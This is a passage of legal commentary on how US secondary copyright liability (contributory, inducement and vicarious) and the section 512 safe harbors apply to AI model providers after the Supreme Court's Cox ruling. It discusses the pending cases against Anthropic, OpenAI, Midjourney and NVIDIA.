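At least one judge has allowed for a duty to respond to infringement notices. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a photographer's claims against Twitter (now X) go forward, based on his allegation that Twitter ignored more than a hundred takedown notices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm concludes that *Cox* does not protect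 willful blindness to specific infringement. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, which repeats the rule that a company is not contributorily liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement. The ruling also came before the photographer had to prove his allegations. Still, an AI provider that ignores copyright owners' notices would be relying on other judges to disagree with this one.

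### Hosted, open-weight and fine-tuned models

A general hosted model almost certainly has enough lawful uses. People ask chatbots to draft letters and fix code, and image services produce many pictures that resemble no protected work. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) puts such tools in the same category as internet access and the video recorder, if the company does not market, design or steer them toward infringement. Some models draw protected characters at high rates when researchers ask for them, but this does not change the conclusion. The test concerns what a service is capable of, and those experiments did not measure what customers ordinarily request.

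The developer of an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as Sony in 1984, because it releases a general-purpose tool and may have no contact with a user after the download. Before *Cox*, this lack of contact gave it a significant legal advantage over hosted services. The two now face roughly equal risk of contributory liability, although a hosted provider is still more exposed to claims that it made the copy itself or controlled the person who did.

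Fine-tuned models are a harder case. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight image model on a few hundred pictures of the plumber and publishes it as a plumber generator. Almost every output will show the character. The hobbyist could argue that parody, commentary, and work by artists who have the owner's permission are substantial lawful uses. The owner would answer that hardly anyone downloads the model for those uses. The hobbyist has an argument because the standard refers to capability, but the plumber generator is much closer to a service tailored to infringement than a general model is.

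A model fine-tuned on one illustrator is easier to defend than one fine-tuned on one character. Copyright does not protect an artistic style, so the model can produce new pictures in the illustrator's manner without copying any particular drawing. The defence weakens if the model mostly reproduces the illustrator's existing characters and compositions. In either case, the natural defendant is the person who fine-tuned the model. The developer of the original model can still rely on that model's other lawful uses.

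The outcome therefore depends largely on how "the service" is defined. If it is the entire product, a company could attach an infringing tool to a respectable platform and defend the tool by pointing to the platform's lawful uses. But if a copyright owner may define the service as narrowly as she likes, any product could be exposed to liability, since even the Betamax could be described as a service for recording Disney films.

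A case against NVIDIA is the first to test this for AI. Three authors allege that NVIDIA gave customers scripts, or small automated programs, to download and prepare The Pile, a training dataset that included about 196,640 books from a pirate source. NVIDIA (2026) argued that the scripts were part of its NeMo Megatron Framework, a general-purpose platform for building AI models that has substantial legitimate uses. In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that he considered the specific scripts rather than the framework because the authors alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. He also accepted inducement as an alternative theory.

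The patent statute gives his approach some support because it refers to selling a "component" made for infringement. But the authors still have to prove their allegation. The books were only one part of The Pile, and NVIDIA may argue that customers could use the scripts to obtain the rest lawfully.

His reasoning does not extend easily to a model's ability to draw a particular character. NVIDIA's scripts were separate programs with a single job, and the company could have left them out. An image model has no separate component for drawing the character. It uses the same weights to draw other figures, so a copyright owner who challenges that ability is challenging one use of a general tool. If the service added a button labelled with the character's name, or a preset that the company had fine-tuned on the character, a court following Tigar could examine that button or preset alone. Arnold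 & Porter similarly warns companies against building workflows specifically for unauthorized reproduction.

### What happened to the claims against AI companies

*Concord v. Anthropic* has been litigated under the law as it stood both before and after *Cox*. Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic because its chatbot Claude had produced their song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee, in California, dismissed the contributory claim because the publishers had not identified specific infringements by users or shown that Anthropic knew of any (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music*, 2025).

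The publishers tried again, alleging that Anthropic's own filters, or "guardrails", analysed prompts and outputs and so alerted the company when users obtained lyrics. In October 2025 Lee allowed the claim to proceed because these allegations made it plausible that Anthropic knew of specific infringements, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* notes that Anthropic had developed the guardrails before the publishers sued.

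Under the old test, a filter could hurt the company that installed it, because it helped prove that the company knew of infringement. *Cox* largely reversed this effect, because knowledge alone no longer creates liability and Thomas treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. An AI company can now present its filter as similar evidence.

That same October, Lee refused to let the publishers add claims about downloading with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 and withdrew its vicarious claim after *Cox*, according to Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*. The withdrawal is a little surprising, since the Supreme Court had reviewed only contributory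 liability. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4, 2026, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend.

Both sides in the first suit have moved for summary judgment, the publishers on infringement and Anthropic on fair use and noninfringement. At a hearing on October 30, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling on those motions had been reported by early December.

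The New York Times and the Daily News, which are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to give up the material-contribution claims that had survived in 2025. Judge Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. He also refused to let them add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reproduces the orders. The Center for Investigative Reporting, another plaintiff in the litigation, had already filed a new complaint without its contributory claim.

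The online publisher Ziff Davis also dropped its claim, but on slightly better terms. Stein dismissed the active part with prejudice. The part about later models, from o1 to GPT-5, had been on hold. He dismissed it without prejudice, so Ziff Davis could in principle revive it.

Advance Local and its fellow plaintiffs have also dropped a contributory claim against an AI company. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that most of the remaining claims will go the same way. It also predicts that arguments about tailored technology will almost certainly fail because AI systems can create noninfringing works. The blog's author took part in a brief supporting Anthropic, but the plaintiffs' own decisions also support the prediction. Those decisions are weaker evidence than a judgment would be,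 because no judge in these cases had to decide how *Cox* applies to a company whose model supplies the copied text. Other owners are trying the route that Thomas left open, including Disney and its fellow studios, which accuse Midjourney of intentionally promoting infringement.

### Trademarks and the Inwood rule

Knowledge may still be enough for liability in trademark law, which protects the names, logos and other signs that identify the source of goods. In the leading case, *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), some pharmacists had dispensed generic drugs under another company's brand name. The Supreme Court wrote that a manufacturer is responsible if it intentionally induces infringement, or if it continues to supply someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

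Ochoa observes that the second part of this rule is nearly identical to the one the Court rejected in *Cox*, and that "reason to know" is even looser because it resembles negligence. He expects defendants to challenge *Inwood* and the appeals courts to split. A court that wanted to preserve *Inwood* could note that patent and copyright law rest on the same clause of the Constitution and are both meant to reward creators, while federal trademark law rests on Congress's power over commerce and is meant to prevent confusion among buyers. Ochoa nevertheless sees no good reason for secondary liability to follow different principles in copyright and trademark law.

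As long as *Inwood* remains good law, the owner of the plumber character may do better with a trademark claim. Suppose the character is also a registered trademark, and the owner sends the image service a link to the subscriber's shirt shop. If the service keeps making plumber designs for that subscriber, it is arguably continuing to supply a known infringer. The same notice would do little to support a contributory copyright claim after *Cox*.

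The trademark claim also has limits. It requires commercial use that is likely to confuse buyers, so it would not cover a subscriber who only keeps the picture on a phone. *Inwood* refers to supplying a particular infringer, so knowing that some unidentified subscribers sell counterfeits may not be enough. The drug makers in *Inwood* also supplied the capsules that pharmacists passed off as the brand, whereas an image service supplies a design that someone else prints on a shirt, which a court might consider too remote. A developer that published its weights a year ago can also argue that it no longer supplies the shirt seller with anything.

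## Inducement: what counts as encouraging users to infringe

After *Cox*, a copyright owner will usually have to prove inducement to hold a general-purpose AI service contributorily liable. Inducement is a theory within contributory infringement, not a separate claim. In a lawsuit over songs in Meta's music libraries, a judge took this view and relied on *Cox* to dismiss a stand-alone inducement claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026).

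The inducement rule comes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. Several film studios are now trying to apply it to companies whose AI models generate pictures and video.

### What Grokster and StreamCast did

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Neither company ran a central server, so neither could see which files people copied. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted works, and the defendants conceded that most downloads infringed. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for the defendants, because the software had lawful uses and the defendants did not know of specific infringements at a time when they could have acted to stop them.

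All nine justices voted to set that ruling aside. Justice Souter's opinion made distributors liable if they aim to promote infringement, as shown by "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement". Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, and neither is providing ordinary services such as technical support and software updates.

Souter emphasized three kinds of evidence. The first was that both companies tried to attract people who already wanted to infringe. When record companies sued Napster, StreamCast advertised to users of Napster-compatible programs, and one of its executives wrote about capturing "the flood of their 32 million users" if Napster closed. Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it. Both companies also helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films.

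The second was that neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of watching its network. Grokster emailed warnings to some users but never blocked anyone. The third was that both companies sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

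The evidence of intent in *Grokster* did not all carry equal weight. Justice Souter wrote that the advertising revenue would not prove intent by itself. In a footnote, he added that if a product had substantial lawful uses, a court could not hold the company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement, without other evidence of intent. For such a product, the lack of a filter can only support other evidence.

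Two other footnotes matter to AI companies. In one, Souter counted StreamCast's draft advertisements as evidence of what the company wanted, even though it may never have released some of them. In the other, he explained that the wrongful act includes distributing the product as well as sending a message encouraging infringement, so a copyright owner may be able to recover for infringements by people who never saw an advertisement.

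The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding the companies liable. Grokster settled, and in 2006 the trial court held StreamCast liable.

### The same evidence at an AI company

Advertisements are the easiest evidence to recognize. A provider that shows a famous character and invites customers to make their own images of it is doing roughly what Souter described. Vaguer slogans are safer. Sony's advertisements urged Betamax buyers to "record favorite shows" and "build a library", and Souter observed that neither use was necessarily infringing. An image service that promises to draw anything its customers can imagine could likewise argue that the use it advertises is not necessarily infringing.

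Sample prompts can be worse for a provider than a slogan, because Souter's opinion lists instructions on how to infringe among its examples of inducement. Suppose the image service displays a picture of the famous plumber with a button that reuses the prompt. A subscriber who presses it has followed the company's directions, perhaps without recognizing the character. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model cannot control later users, but it chooses the sample pictures it publishes with the weights.

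Showcase galleries are more ambiguous evidence of inducement, since software may fill them automatically with whatever users make. A gallery that employees curate is less neutral. StreamCast's program let users search specifically for "Top 40" songs, which were bound to be copyrighted. A search box that finds any word in any user's prompt is more neutral than that feature.

Internal messages can establish a company's intent when a gallery or slogan leaves it unclear. StreamCast's executives tracked how many songs by certain artists were on their network and wanted more than their rivals had. An AI company might similarly measure how accurately its model draws superheroes. The measurements alone would not show whether the company planned to sell that ability or block it, so a court would look at what employees wrote about the results.

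If a service blocks violence and nudity but not protected characters, this shows that the company can filter, which also matters for vicarious liability. It is weaker evidence that the company wants users to infringe, because infringement is harder to recognize than nudity. A moderator can see nudity in the picture itself, but a picture of a superhero may be a parody or licensed. The provider could block characters' names fairly easily, but this would also stop some lawful pictures.

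### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. A federal court in Los Angeles has combined the cases. The studios mainly argue that Midjourney makes the copies itself. According to the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), the studios plead secondary liability in case Midjourney succeeds in blaming its subscribers.

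Disney and Universal's evidence of encouragement centres on Midjourney's Explore page, a public gallery of images generated for subscribers. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) includes screenshots of the page's results for "Iron Man", "Yoda", "Shrek" and dozens of other searches. The studios say the page advertises Midjourney's ability to copy their characters and helps visitors get similar results by displaying the prompt behind each image.

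The complaint also says that Midjourney blocks violence and nudity but chose not to use the copyright filters other AI services have adopted. Midjourney's terms let it close repeat infringers' accounts, but the studios call this "lip service". The studios wrote to Midjourney before suing. Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter but did not contact Disney again, and it never answered Universal. Warner's complaint adds that Midjourney at first stopped subscribers from animating some images of protected characters, then removed the restriction and presented the change as an improvement.

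Midjourney (2025) answered that its platform creates images only as users direct and that its terms forbid users to infringe. It said it cannot know whether an image infringes without notice from the owner and information about how the image is being used, because people also draw famous characters for non-commercial fan art, experiments and social commentary. It argued that the studios could have reported particular images through its takedown procedure but had not. It admitted moderating violence and nudity. It also said that the complaint alleged infringing promotion without giving any examples.

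In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the pleadings, in which the court rules from the complaints and answers alone and assumes the studios' factual allegations are true. *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, compares the motion to OpenAI's successful use of *Cox*. But the newspapers suing OpenAI gave up claims based on knowledge and material contribution, whereas the studios allege that Midjourney encouraged infringement, and *Cox* still allows claims on that basis.

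Midjourney argues in its motion for judgment that neither Disney's nor Warner's complaint describes affirmative encouragement to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney also denied there was any evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material.

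The studios replied in August that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent and that the motion does not address vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Two weeks later, Midjourney called those allegations conclusory and said that some concerned the conduct of third parties (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The motion was still pending before Judge Kronstadt in October (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026), and no ruling had been reported by early December.

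Midjourney is right that the third-party posts are weak evidence of inducement. The complaint devotes several pages to Reddit users who posted pictures of Stormtroopers and Minions and swapped prompts. Those posts show that customers want such pictures, but *Grokster* was decided on what the companies themselves said and did. The unanswered letters are weak evidence too, because they show that Midjourney knew about the problem, and *Cox* held that knowledge does not establish intent.

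Midjourney's denial that it displayed anything protected is much less convincing, given the screenshots. Its better argument is that displaying a picture is not the same as encouraging someone to copy it. A person who searches for Iron Man already has the character in mind. The studios allege that Midjourney curates the results, but only "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they do not yet have direct proof. If employees picked the images, the page starts to look like an advertisement, but Midjourney will have a stronger defence if an algorithm simply ranks popular pictures.

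Together, the allegations about the gallery, the prompts and the missing filter are probably enough for the claim to continue at this stage. Proving it will be harder, and the financial evidence helps the studios less than it helped the plaintiffs in *Grokster*. Midjourney's subscriptions cost $10 to $120 a month, and the studios say its revenue reached $300 million in 2024. Customers can buy extra processing time, but every plan above the cheapest includes unlimited images in a slower mode, so another picture of Yoda may earn the company nothing. Nobody has publicly shown what share of Midjourney's images infringe.

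The studios must also prove that users infringed. Midjourney can argue that pictures ordered by the studios' own investigators do not count, because a copyright owner cannot infringe its own work. In June 2026 the court refused to make the studios disclose the prompts that had failed to produce the images in their complaint (Tushnet 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Those prompts might have shown how much effort it took to get a protected character. The Explore page helps the studios show infringement by users, because other subscribers made the pictures on it. But Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, points out that a user may change an output before using it.

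### Hailuo and Stable Diffusion

The same studios have a simpler inducement argument against the makers of Hailuo, a video generator. In September 2025 they sued the Chinese company MiniMax and the Singapore company Nanonoble, also in Los Angeles. They allege that the defendants used the studios' characters in advertisements and promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government also observed that MiniMax had advertised its ability to make protected characters.

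The slogan alone would not prove much, since a pocket film studio could make original films. Advertisements that show the studios' characters are much closer to those in *Grokster*. If the studios prove that MiniMax chose and published these advertisements, they will not need to argue that a gallery counts as marketing.

An earlier ruling, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), accepted a broader theory. Judge William Orrick allowed artists to pursue an inducement claim against Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. The artists cited research showing that such models sometimes reproduce training images, as well as a public statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick found it plausible that the model infringed in ordinary use and that the company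 had designed it to do so. Stability called the reproductions a glitch, but he left that dispute for later.

That reasoning was questionable even in 2024 and looks weaker since *Cox*. The Betamax rule, which *Grokster* kept, protects Stable Diffusion's design because the model has many lawful uses. The chief executive's remark, unlike the design, is the company's own statement, but it describes what the model can do and does not obviously invite anyone to copy a picture. An artist bringing the claim now would have a stronger case with an advertisement or a sample prompt.

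### Does the rule reward filtering?

Inducement liability gives providers a reason to be careful about marketing. A company can review its advertisements, keep famous characters out of its sample prompts and tell users not to infringe, without changing the model. How much a filter helps the company depends on what else the copyright owner can prove.

| | No copyright filter | Effective copyright filter |
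|---|---|---|
| **No evidence of encouragement** | No liability for inducement | No liability for inducement |
| **Evidence of encouragement** | The missing filter strengthens the owner's case | The filter is evidence against intent, and fewer infringements occur |

A provider that is confident of staying in the top row gains nothing under this rule by filtering, however often its users infringe. It may not even need to enforce its stated policy. But a policy against infringement is less useful to a company whose own messages contradict it. Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favour, but warnings did not protect Grokster from liability. Cox did more to enforce its policy, but the bigger difference was that Grokster had also courted Napster's users.

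Midjourney could weaken the studios' inducement case with little effort by removing protected characters from the Explore page and hiding the prompts. This would benefit the studios because visitors would see fewer copies, but subscribers could generate Yoda as easily as before.

But few companies can be certain that they belong in the top row. An employee may post a superhero picture to celebrate a new model, or write an unwise message that the other side obtains in a lawsuit. A filter helps protect the company in such cases. It is evidence that the company wanted to prevent infringement, and blocking a thousand characters could greatly reduce an award of statutory damages. This protection is most valuable to a company with a large staff and a lot of marketing, and least valuable to a small developer that publishes a model with a plain description.

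The rule may also discourage companies from experimenting with filters. In its allegation about the animation block, Warner treats removing a safeguard as an affirmative step, and a company that never had a safeguard cannot be accused of removing one. Removing a filter does not prove that a company wants users to infringe, since the filter may have blocked too many lawful requests. But a cautious lawyer might advise against trying a filter that the company may later want to remove, or at least insist that engineers record why they removed it.

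## Vicarious liability: control over users and profit from their acts

A provider can be vicariously liable for infringement by users it could have stopped, even if it never encouraged them to infringe. The copyright owner must prove that the provider had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. This form of liability grew out of the rule that employers answer for their employees' wrongs and, like that rule, does not depend on what the defendant knew or wanted.

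### From record counters to Napster

According to Marquette University Law School, courts first extended the employers' rule to dance halls in a handful of cases from the 1920s to the 1940s. A hall's owner was liable when a band played songs without permission, even if the band was an independent business and the owner had no say in what it played. A landlord who charged a fixed rent and did not supervise the tenant was not liable for the tenant's infringement.

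The modern test comes from *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963). The Green chain let another company, Jalen, run the record counters in 23 of its stores, and Jalen sold unlicensed records. Croft (1964), in *Copyrights-Liability of Store Owner for Sale of Infringing Phonograph Records by Concessionaire*, describes the arrangement. Jalen's staff had to follow Green's rules, and Green could dismiss them for misconduct. Green collected the counters' takings and kept 10–12%. Shoppers did not know that a separate company ran the counters.

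The trial judge dismissed the claim against Green, partly because Green had not known the records were unlicensed. The Second Circuit reversed, finding Green more like a dance-hall owner than a landlord. Croft thought a fixed rent would have made the case closer to the landlord cases.

A store can protect itself against liability for something it did not know about by investigating its supplier, buying insurance, or demanding an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses. This is one answer to the concern that such liability is harsh. Green had an indemnity from Jalen. Croft added that record pirates were often small, obscure and unable to pay, while a store was probably solvent and easy to find. Much the same is true of shirt sellers and image services, although an indemnity from a subscriber would be worth little.

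The Ninth Circuit applied the test to an online file-sharing service in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001). Napster's computers held an index of file names, while the songs stayed on users' machines. Napster had reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and it could search the index for infringing songs. The court held that a company with such a right must use it "to its fullest extent" to avoid vicarious liability.

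But the court limited what Napster had to police to the file names, because the system did not read the contents of files beyond checking their format. Users typed those names and sometimes misspelled them, but the names had to be roughly right for anyone to find the songs. For the financial benefit requirement, it was enough that Napster's future revenue depended on gaining users and that more music attracted more of them. Napster could not comply with the court order that followed and had to shut down.

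### Why the claim survives Cox

Napster relied on the Betamax rule, but the Ninth Circuit held that it does not apply to vicarious liability. The rule concerns proof of intent, which a vicarious claim does not require. The intent requirement in *Cox* does not apply to vicarious claims for the same reason, and Ochoa notes that the Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious liability in *Cox*.

Courts have continued to accept vicarious liability claims. In the suit over Meta's music libraries, the judge read *Cox* as recognizing two categories of secondary liability, contributory and vicarious, according to Loeb & Loeb. The photographer suing Twitter kept his vicarious claim along with his other copyright claims, Frankfurt Kurnit reports.

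Defendants can still use Justice Thomas's reasoning in *Cox*. Perplexity quotes his reluctance to expand secondary liability and urges the court to be wary of "novel theories of financial benefit". Copyright owners can answer that vicarious liability is not novel. Ochoa recounts that in 1976 a House committee considered exempting venue owners from liability for independent contractors and refused, calling the principle well established. That statement is in a committee report, not the statute, so it may not persuade judges who look only at the text. *Cox* therefore gives courts a reason to reject ambitious vicarious claims, but not to abolish the doctrine. Even so, the music publishers suing Anthropic dropped their vicarious claims.

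### Control over a model

A company that hosts an image model has more control over its users than Napster did. It receives each prompt, makes the picture on its own computers, and can refuse a single request without closing the user's account.

Creative Commons' *Style, Copyright, and Generative AI Part 2* (March 2023) argued that image generators lack practical control over users, because users can produce a copyrighted character with generic words and a filter that blocked names would also stop parodies. The post compared image generators to Google and Visa in two cases brought by the photo publisher Perfect 10. Google linked to infringing websites and Visa processed payments for them, but the Ninth Circuit held that neither could control what the websites did.

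The comparison fits image generation poorly, because the infringing websites ran on other people's computers, while the image service runs on its own computers. The practical argument is also weaker now, since some of the services that Hoag and colleagues tested in 2026 refused most prompts that named a protected subject. But Creative Commons was right about generic words, because the models seldom refused prompts that described a protected subject without naming it.

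Napster's ability to police its users was limited to searching file names, and a court might apply similar reasoning to AI providers. A service that checks only the words of a prompt can block the name "Mario", but may miss a request for a plumber with a moustache and a red cap. A service that also runs image-recognition software on finished pictures can detect the character there, so its control extends further.

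The Google and Visa cases are a better guide to the shirts. The image service can close the subscriber's account, but that doesn't stop the subscriber from printing a picture already saved to a laptop. If the owner can prove only that selling the shirts infringed, the provider can plausibly argue that it had no ability to supervise the sales.

A developer that releases its weights has almost no control over what people do with them. Ochoa says the same of Grokster, which could not control how people used its software after distributing it. An open-weight developer may forbid infringement in its licence, but the test requires the ability to supervise users as well as the right to do so. A company that hosts the same model for paying customers is in a different position.

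### Filters as proof of control

The trial judge in *Napster* said that the company's improved methods of blocking users were "tantamount to an admission" that it could police its service. A court might say the same about an AI company's filter. After *Cox*, the filter is useful evidence that the company did not intend infringement, but in a vicarious claim it helps the copyright owner prove control. Every infringing picture the filter fails to block may also suggest that the company did not use its control fully.

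Companies can respond by giving up control. After Napster lost, Ochoa explains, Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that did not need a central index. The music industry then had to deal with services that could not block anything even if a court ordered them to. The equivalent for an AI developer is to release its model's weights.

The usual reply is that the law holds a company liable for failing to use control it already has, not for having a filter. The appeals court's reasoning in *A&M Records v. Napster* supports this. The court agreed only in part with the trial judge, and relied on Napster's right to close accounts and its ability to search its own index. On that reasoning, a host that can close accounts and refuse prompts has control whether or not it installs a filter. It would gain little by leaving the filter out, and would lose a way to reduce the number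 of infringements it might have to pay for.

This reply works better for blocking names, which any host can do, than for tools that few companies have. A company that trains software to recognize ten thousand characters in finished pictures can police more, and therefore must police more, while a competitor without that software can say that its system does not examine pictures. The words "fullest extent" make this problem worse because they leave no obvious room for a company that made a reasonable effort but missed some copies.

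The Ninth Circuit softened its rule when it reviewed the court order against Napster. Record companies first had to tell Napster which works they owned and which files contained them. Napster then had to block those files and police its index within the limits of its system. A court could similarly require owners to give an image service a list of their characters before the service had to block them. The service would then know which characters to block, and a company that developed better recognition software would not become responsible for every copyrighted character as a result.

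The risk that developers will release weights to avoid liability is probably modest for large companies, since they would lose subscription revenue. The risk is more serious for a small developer that earns little from hosting. Running a public demonstration of its model gives the developer control over users and adds the cost of filtering, and it can avoid both by publishing the files and closing the demonstration.

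### When a fee is profit from infringement

Vicarious liability requires a direct financial interest as well as control, and copyright owners have had less success proving the financial interest. The leading recent ruling is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), which the Supreme Court later reversed on contributory liability.

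The trial judge had found a financial interest because Cox kept subscribers who infringed so that it could collect their monthly fees. One employee proposed giving a customer another chance and noted that he paid $317.63 a month. The appeals court said this showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access, since subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed.

Sony also argued that the ability to infringe attracted customers. About 13% of Cox's traffic came from file-sharing networks, and over 99% of that file sharing was infringing. Households with at least 20 infringement notices paid more on average than those with one or two. The court replied that people also buy fast connections because they stream lawfully or share the house with several others. Sony had no evidence that anyone chose Cox over a competitor because it was lenient about infringement.

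Sony asked the Supreme Court to decide whether it is enough for a defendant to expect profit from the business in which the infringement occurs. Cox Communications (2024) defended the ruling that the infringement itself must be profitable. The 1976 House report gives Sony's position some support, since it described a defendant who expects commercial gain from the operation and "either direct or indirect benefit" from an infringing performance. The Court denied Sony's petition on June 30, 2025, the same day it agreed to hear Cox's. The denial does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree.

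A flat fee can still count as profit from infringement if infringement is what customers are paying for. Courts call infringement that attracts customers a "draw". The Fourth Circuit contrasted Napster, whose free music drew in users, with America Online, which gave subscribers access to a forum containing infringing material. America Online was not liable because nobody showed that customers had joined for that material or left when it disappeared.

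### Subscriptions, credits and famous characters

An AI company that charges a flat subscription can argue, as Cox did, that it earns the same whatever its users do with the service. Creative Commons made this argument for image generators in 2023. But households need internet access for almost everything, so piracy is rarely why they buy it, whereas people buy an image service for the pictures. It is easier to believe that some customers subscribe because they want pictures of a particular superhero.

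Credits that pay for individual pictures are riskier. If the subscriber spends four credits on four near copies of the famous plumber, the provider has been paid for each one, much as Green took a percentage of each record sale. The provider could answer that pictures of an original plumber would have cost the same. It could cite *White v. DistroKid* (2024), as Perplexity does. In that case, a federal judge in New York found monthly payments to a music distribution service unconnected to infringement because they did not vary with whether an upload was infringing. But Green also took the same percentage of lawful sales and was still held liable. It is harder to determine whether the subscriber would have bought the credits anyway, because the provider's records can show what each credit paid for but not what the customer would otherwise have done.

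These distinctions give providers a reason to prefer flat pricing, even though it does nothing to prevent copying. A service that replaced credits with an unlimited plan would look less like Green's record counters, but its customers might copy more.

The draw argument requires that the plaintiff's own works attract customers. The Ninth Circuit rejected Perfect 10's claim against Giganews, a Usenet subscription service, because it was not clear that Perfect 10's pictures had attracted subscribers. A studio with famous characters can meet that requirement more easily than a little-known illustrator. In *Quizlet*, the claim failed partly because the record had no evidence of such a draw.

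Perplexity's motion against the newspapers also concerns profit. Perplexity does not dispute control at this stage. The newspapers allege that it wins paying subscribers by supplying high-quality journalism and advertises that users can "skip the links". Perplexity answers that summarizing facts is lawful, and that the Chicago Tribune's allegation about profit mentions only New York Times content. The slogan is some evidence that customers want a substitute for reading the articles, but they could get that from a summary that copied no protected wording.

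A filter can also produce evidence of whether infringement draws customers. If cancellations rise after a service starts blocking copyrighted characters, the copyright owner can argue that infringement had been keeping customers. The provider might reply that customers left because the filter blocked too many lawful requests. A company that never tries a filter will have no such cancellation figures to hand over.

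### The claim against Midjourney

Midjourney's July 2026 motion seeks judgment only on contributory infringement, according to Mealey's. The studios' vicarious liability claim would survive even if Midjourney won the motion. The case is in Los Angeles, so *Napster* and the Ninth Circuit's other precedents bind the judge. The Fourth Circuit's ruling is not binding there, though it drew heavily on the Ninth Circuit's America Online decision.

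The studios have good evidence of control, since Midjourney already moderates violence and nudity, can close infringers' accounts, and allegedly once blocked the animation of some protected characters. Midjourney answers that it cannot identify infringement without notice from the owner. If this only means that it lacked knowledge, it is no defence, because vicarious liability does not require knowledge. The argument is stronger if it means that Midjourney lacks the ability to identify infringement. Software that can recognize Yoda cannot reliably decide whether a picture of him is fair use, although Midjourney could still block the character's name.

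Profit will be harder to prove, because most Midjourney plans include unlimited images. Sales of extra processing time would look more like Green's percentage if the studios showed that people bought it to make protected characters. The Reddit posts are weak evidence of inducement but more useful here, because the draw depends on what customers want, not on what Midjourney said. But a few enthusiasts' posts of Stormtroopers do not show why other people subscribed. Midjourney's records could be more informative, particularly on how often paying customers asked for the studios' characters and whether cancellations rose while the animation block was in place.

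## Safe harbors: notice and takedown, and Section 230

A provider that would otherwise be liable may be able to rely on a safe harbor, a statutory rule that shields an intermediary, often on conditions. Two US safe harbors are relevant here. Section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects companies that, among other things, remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 covers most other kinds of claim and has almost no conditions. Congress wrote both for companies that handle material other people supply, so they fit poorly when a company's own model produces the material.

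### The four categories of section 512

Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects four activities, each with its own conditions. A company that qualifies owes no damages for infringement that results from the activity. A court can still issue a limited order against the company, such as an order to close a particular infringer's account.

| Activity | Typical company | Does a newly generated output fit? |
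|---|---|---|
| Passing data along | Internet provider | No. The company must not modify the material, and the user must choose it. |
| Keeping temporary copies to speed up a network | Network operator | No. Someone else must have put the material online. |
| Storing material at a user's direction | Video site, study site | Disputed |
| Linking and searching | Search engine | Only the links fit. |

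An answer engine such as Perplexity could claim the last category for the links beneath a reply, but copying a newspaper's paragraphs into the reply goes beyond linking.

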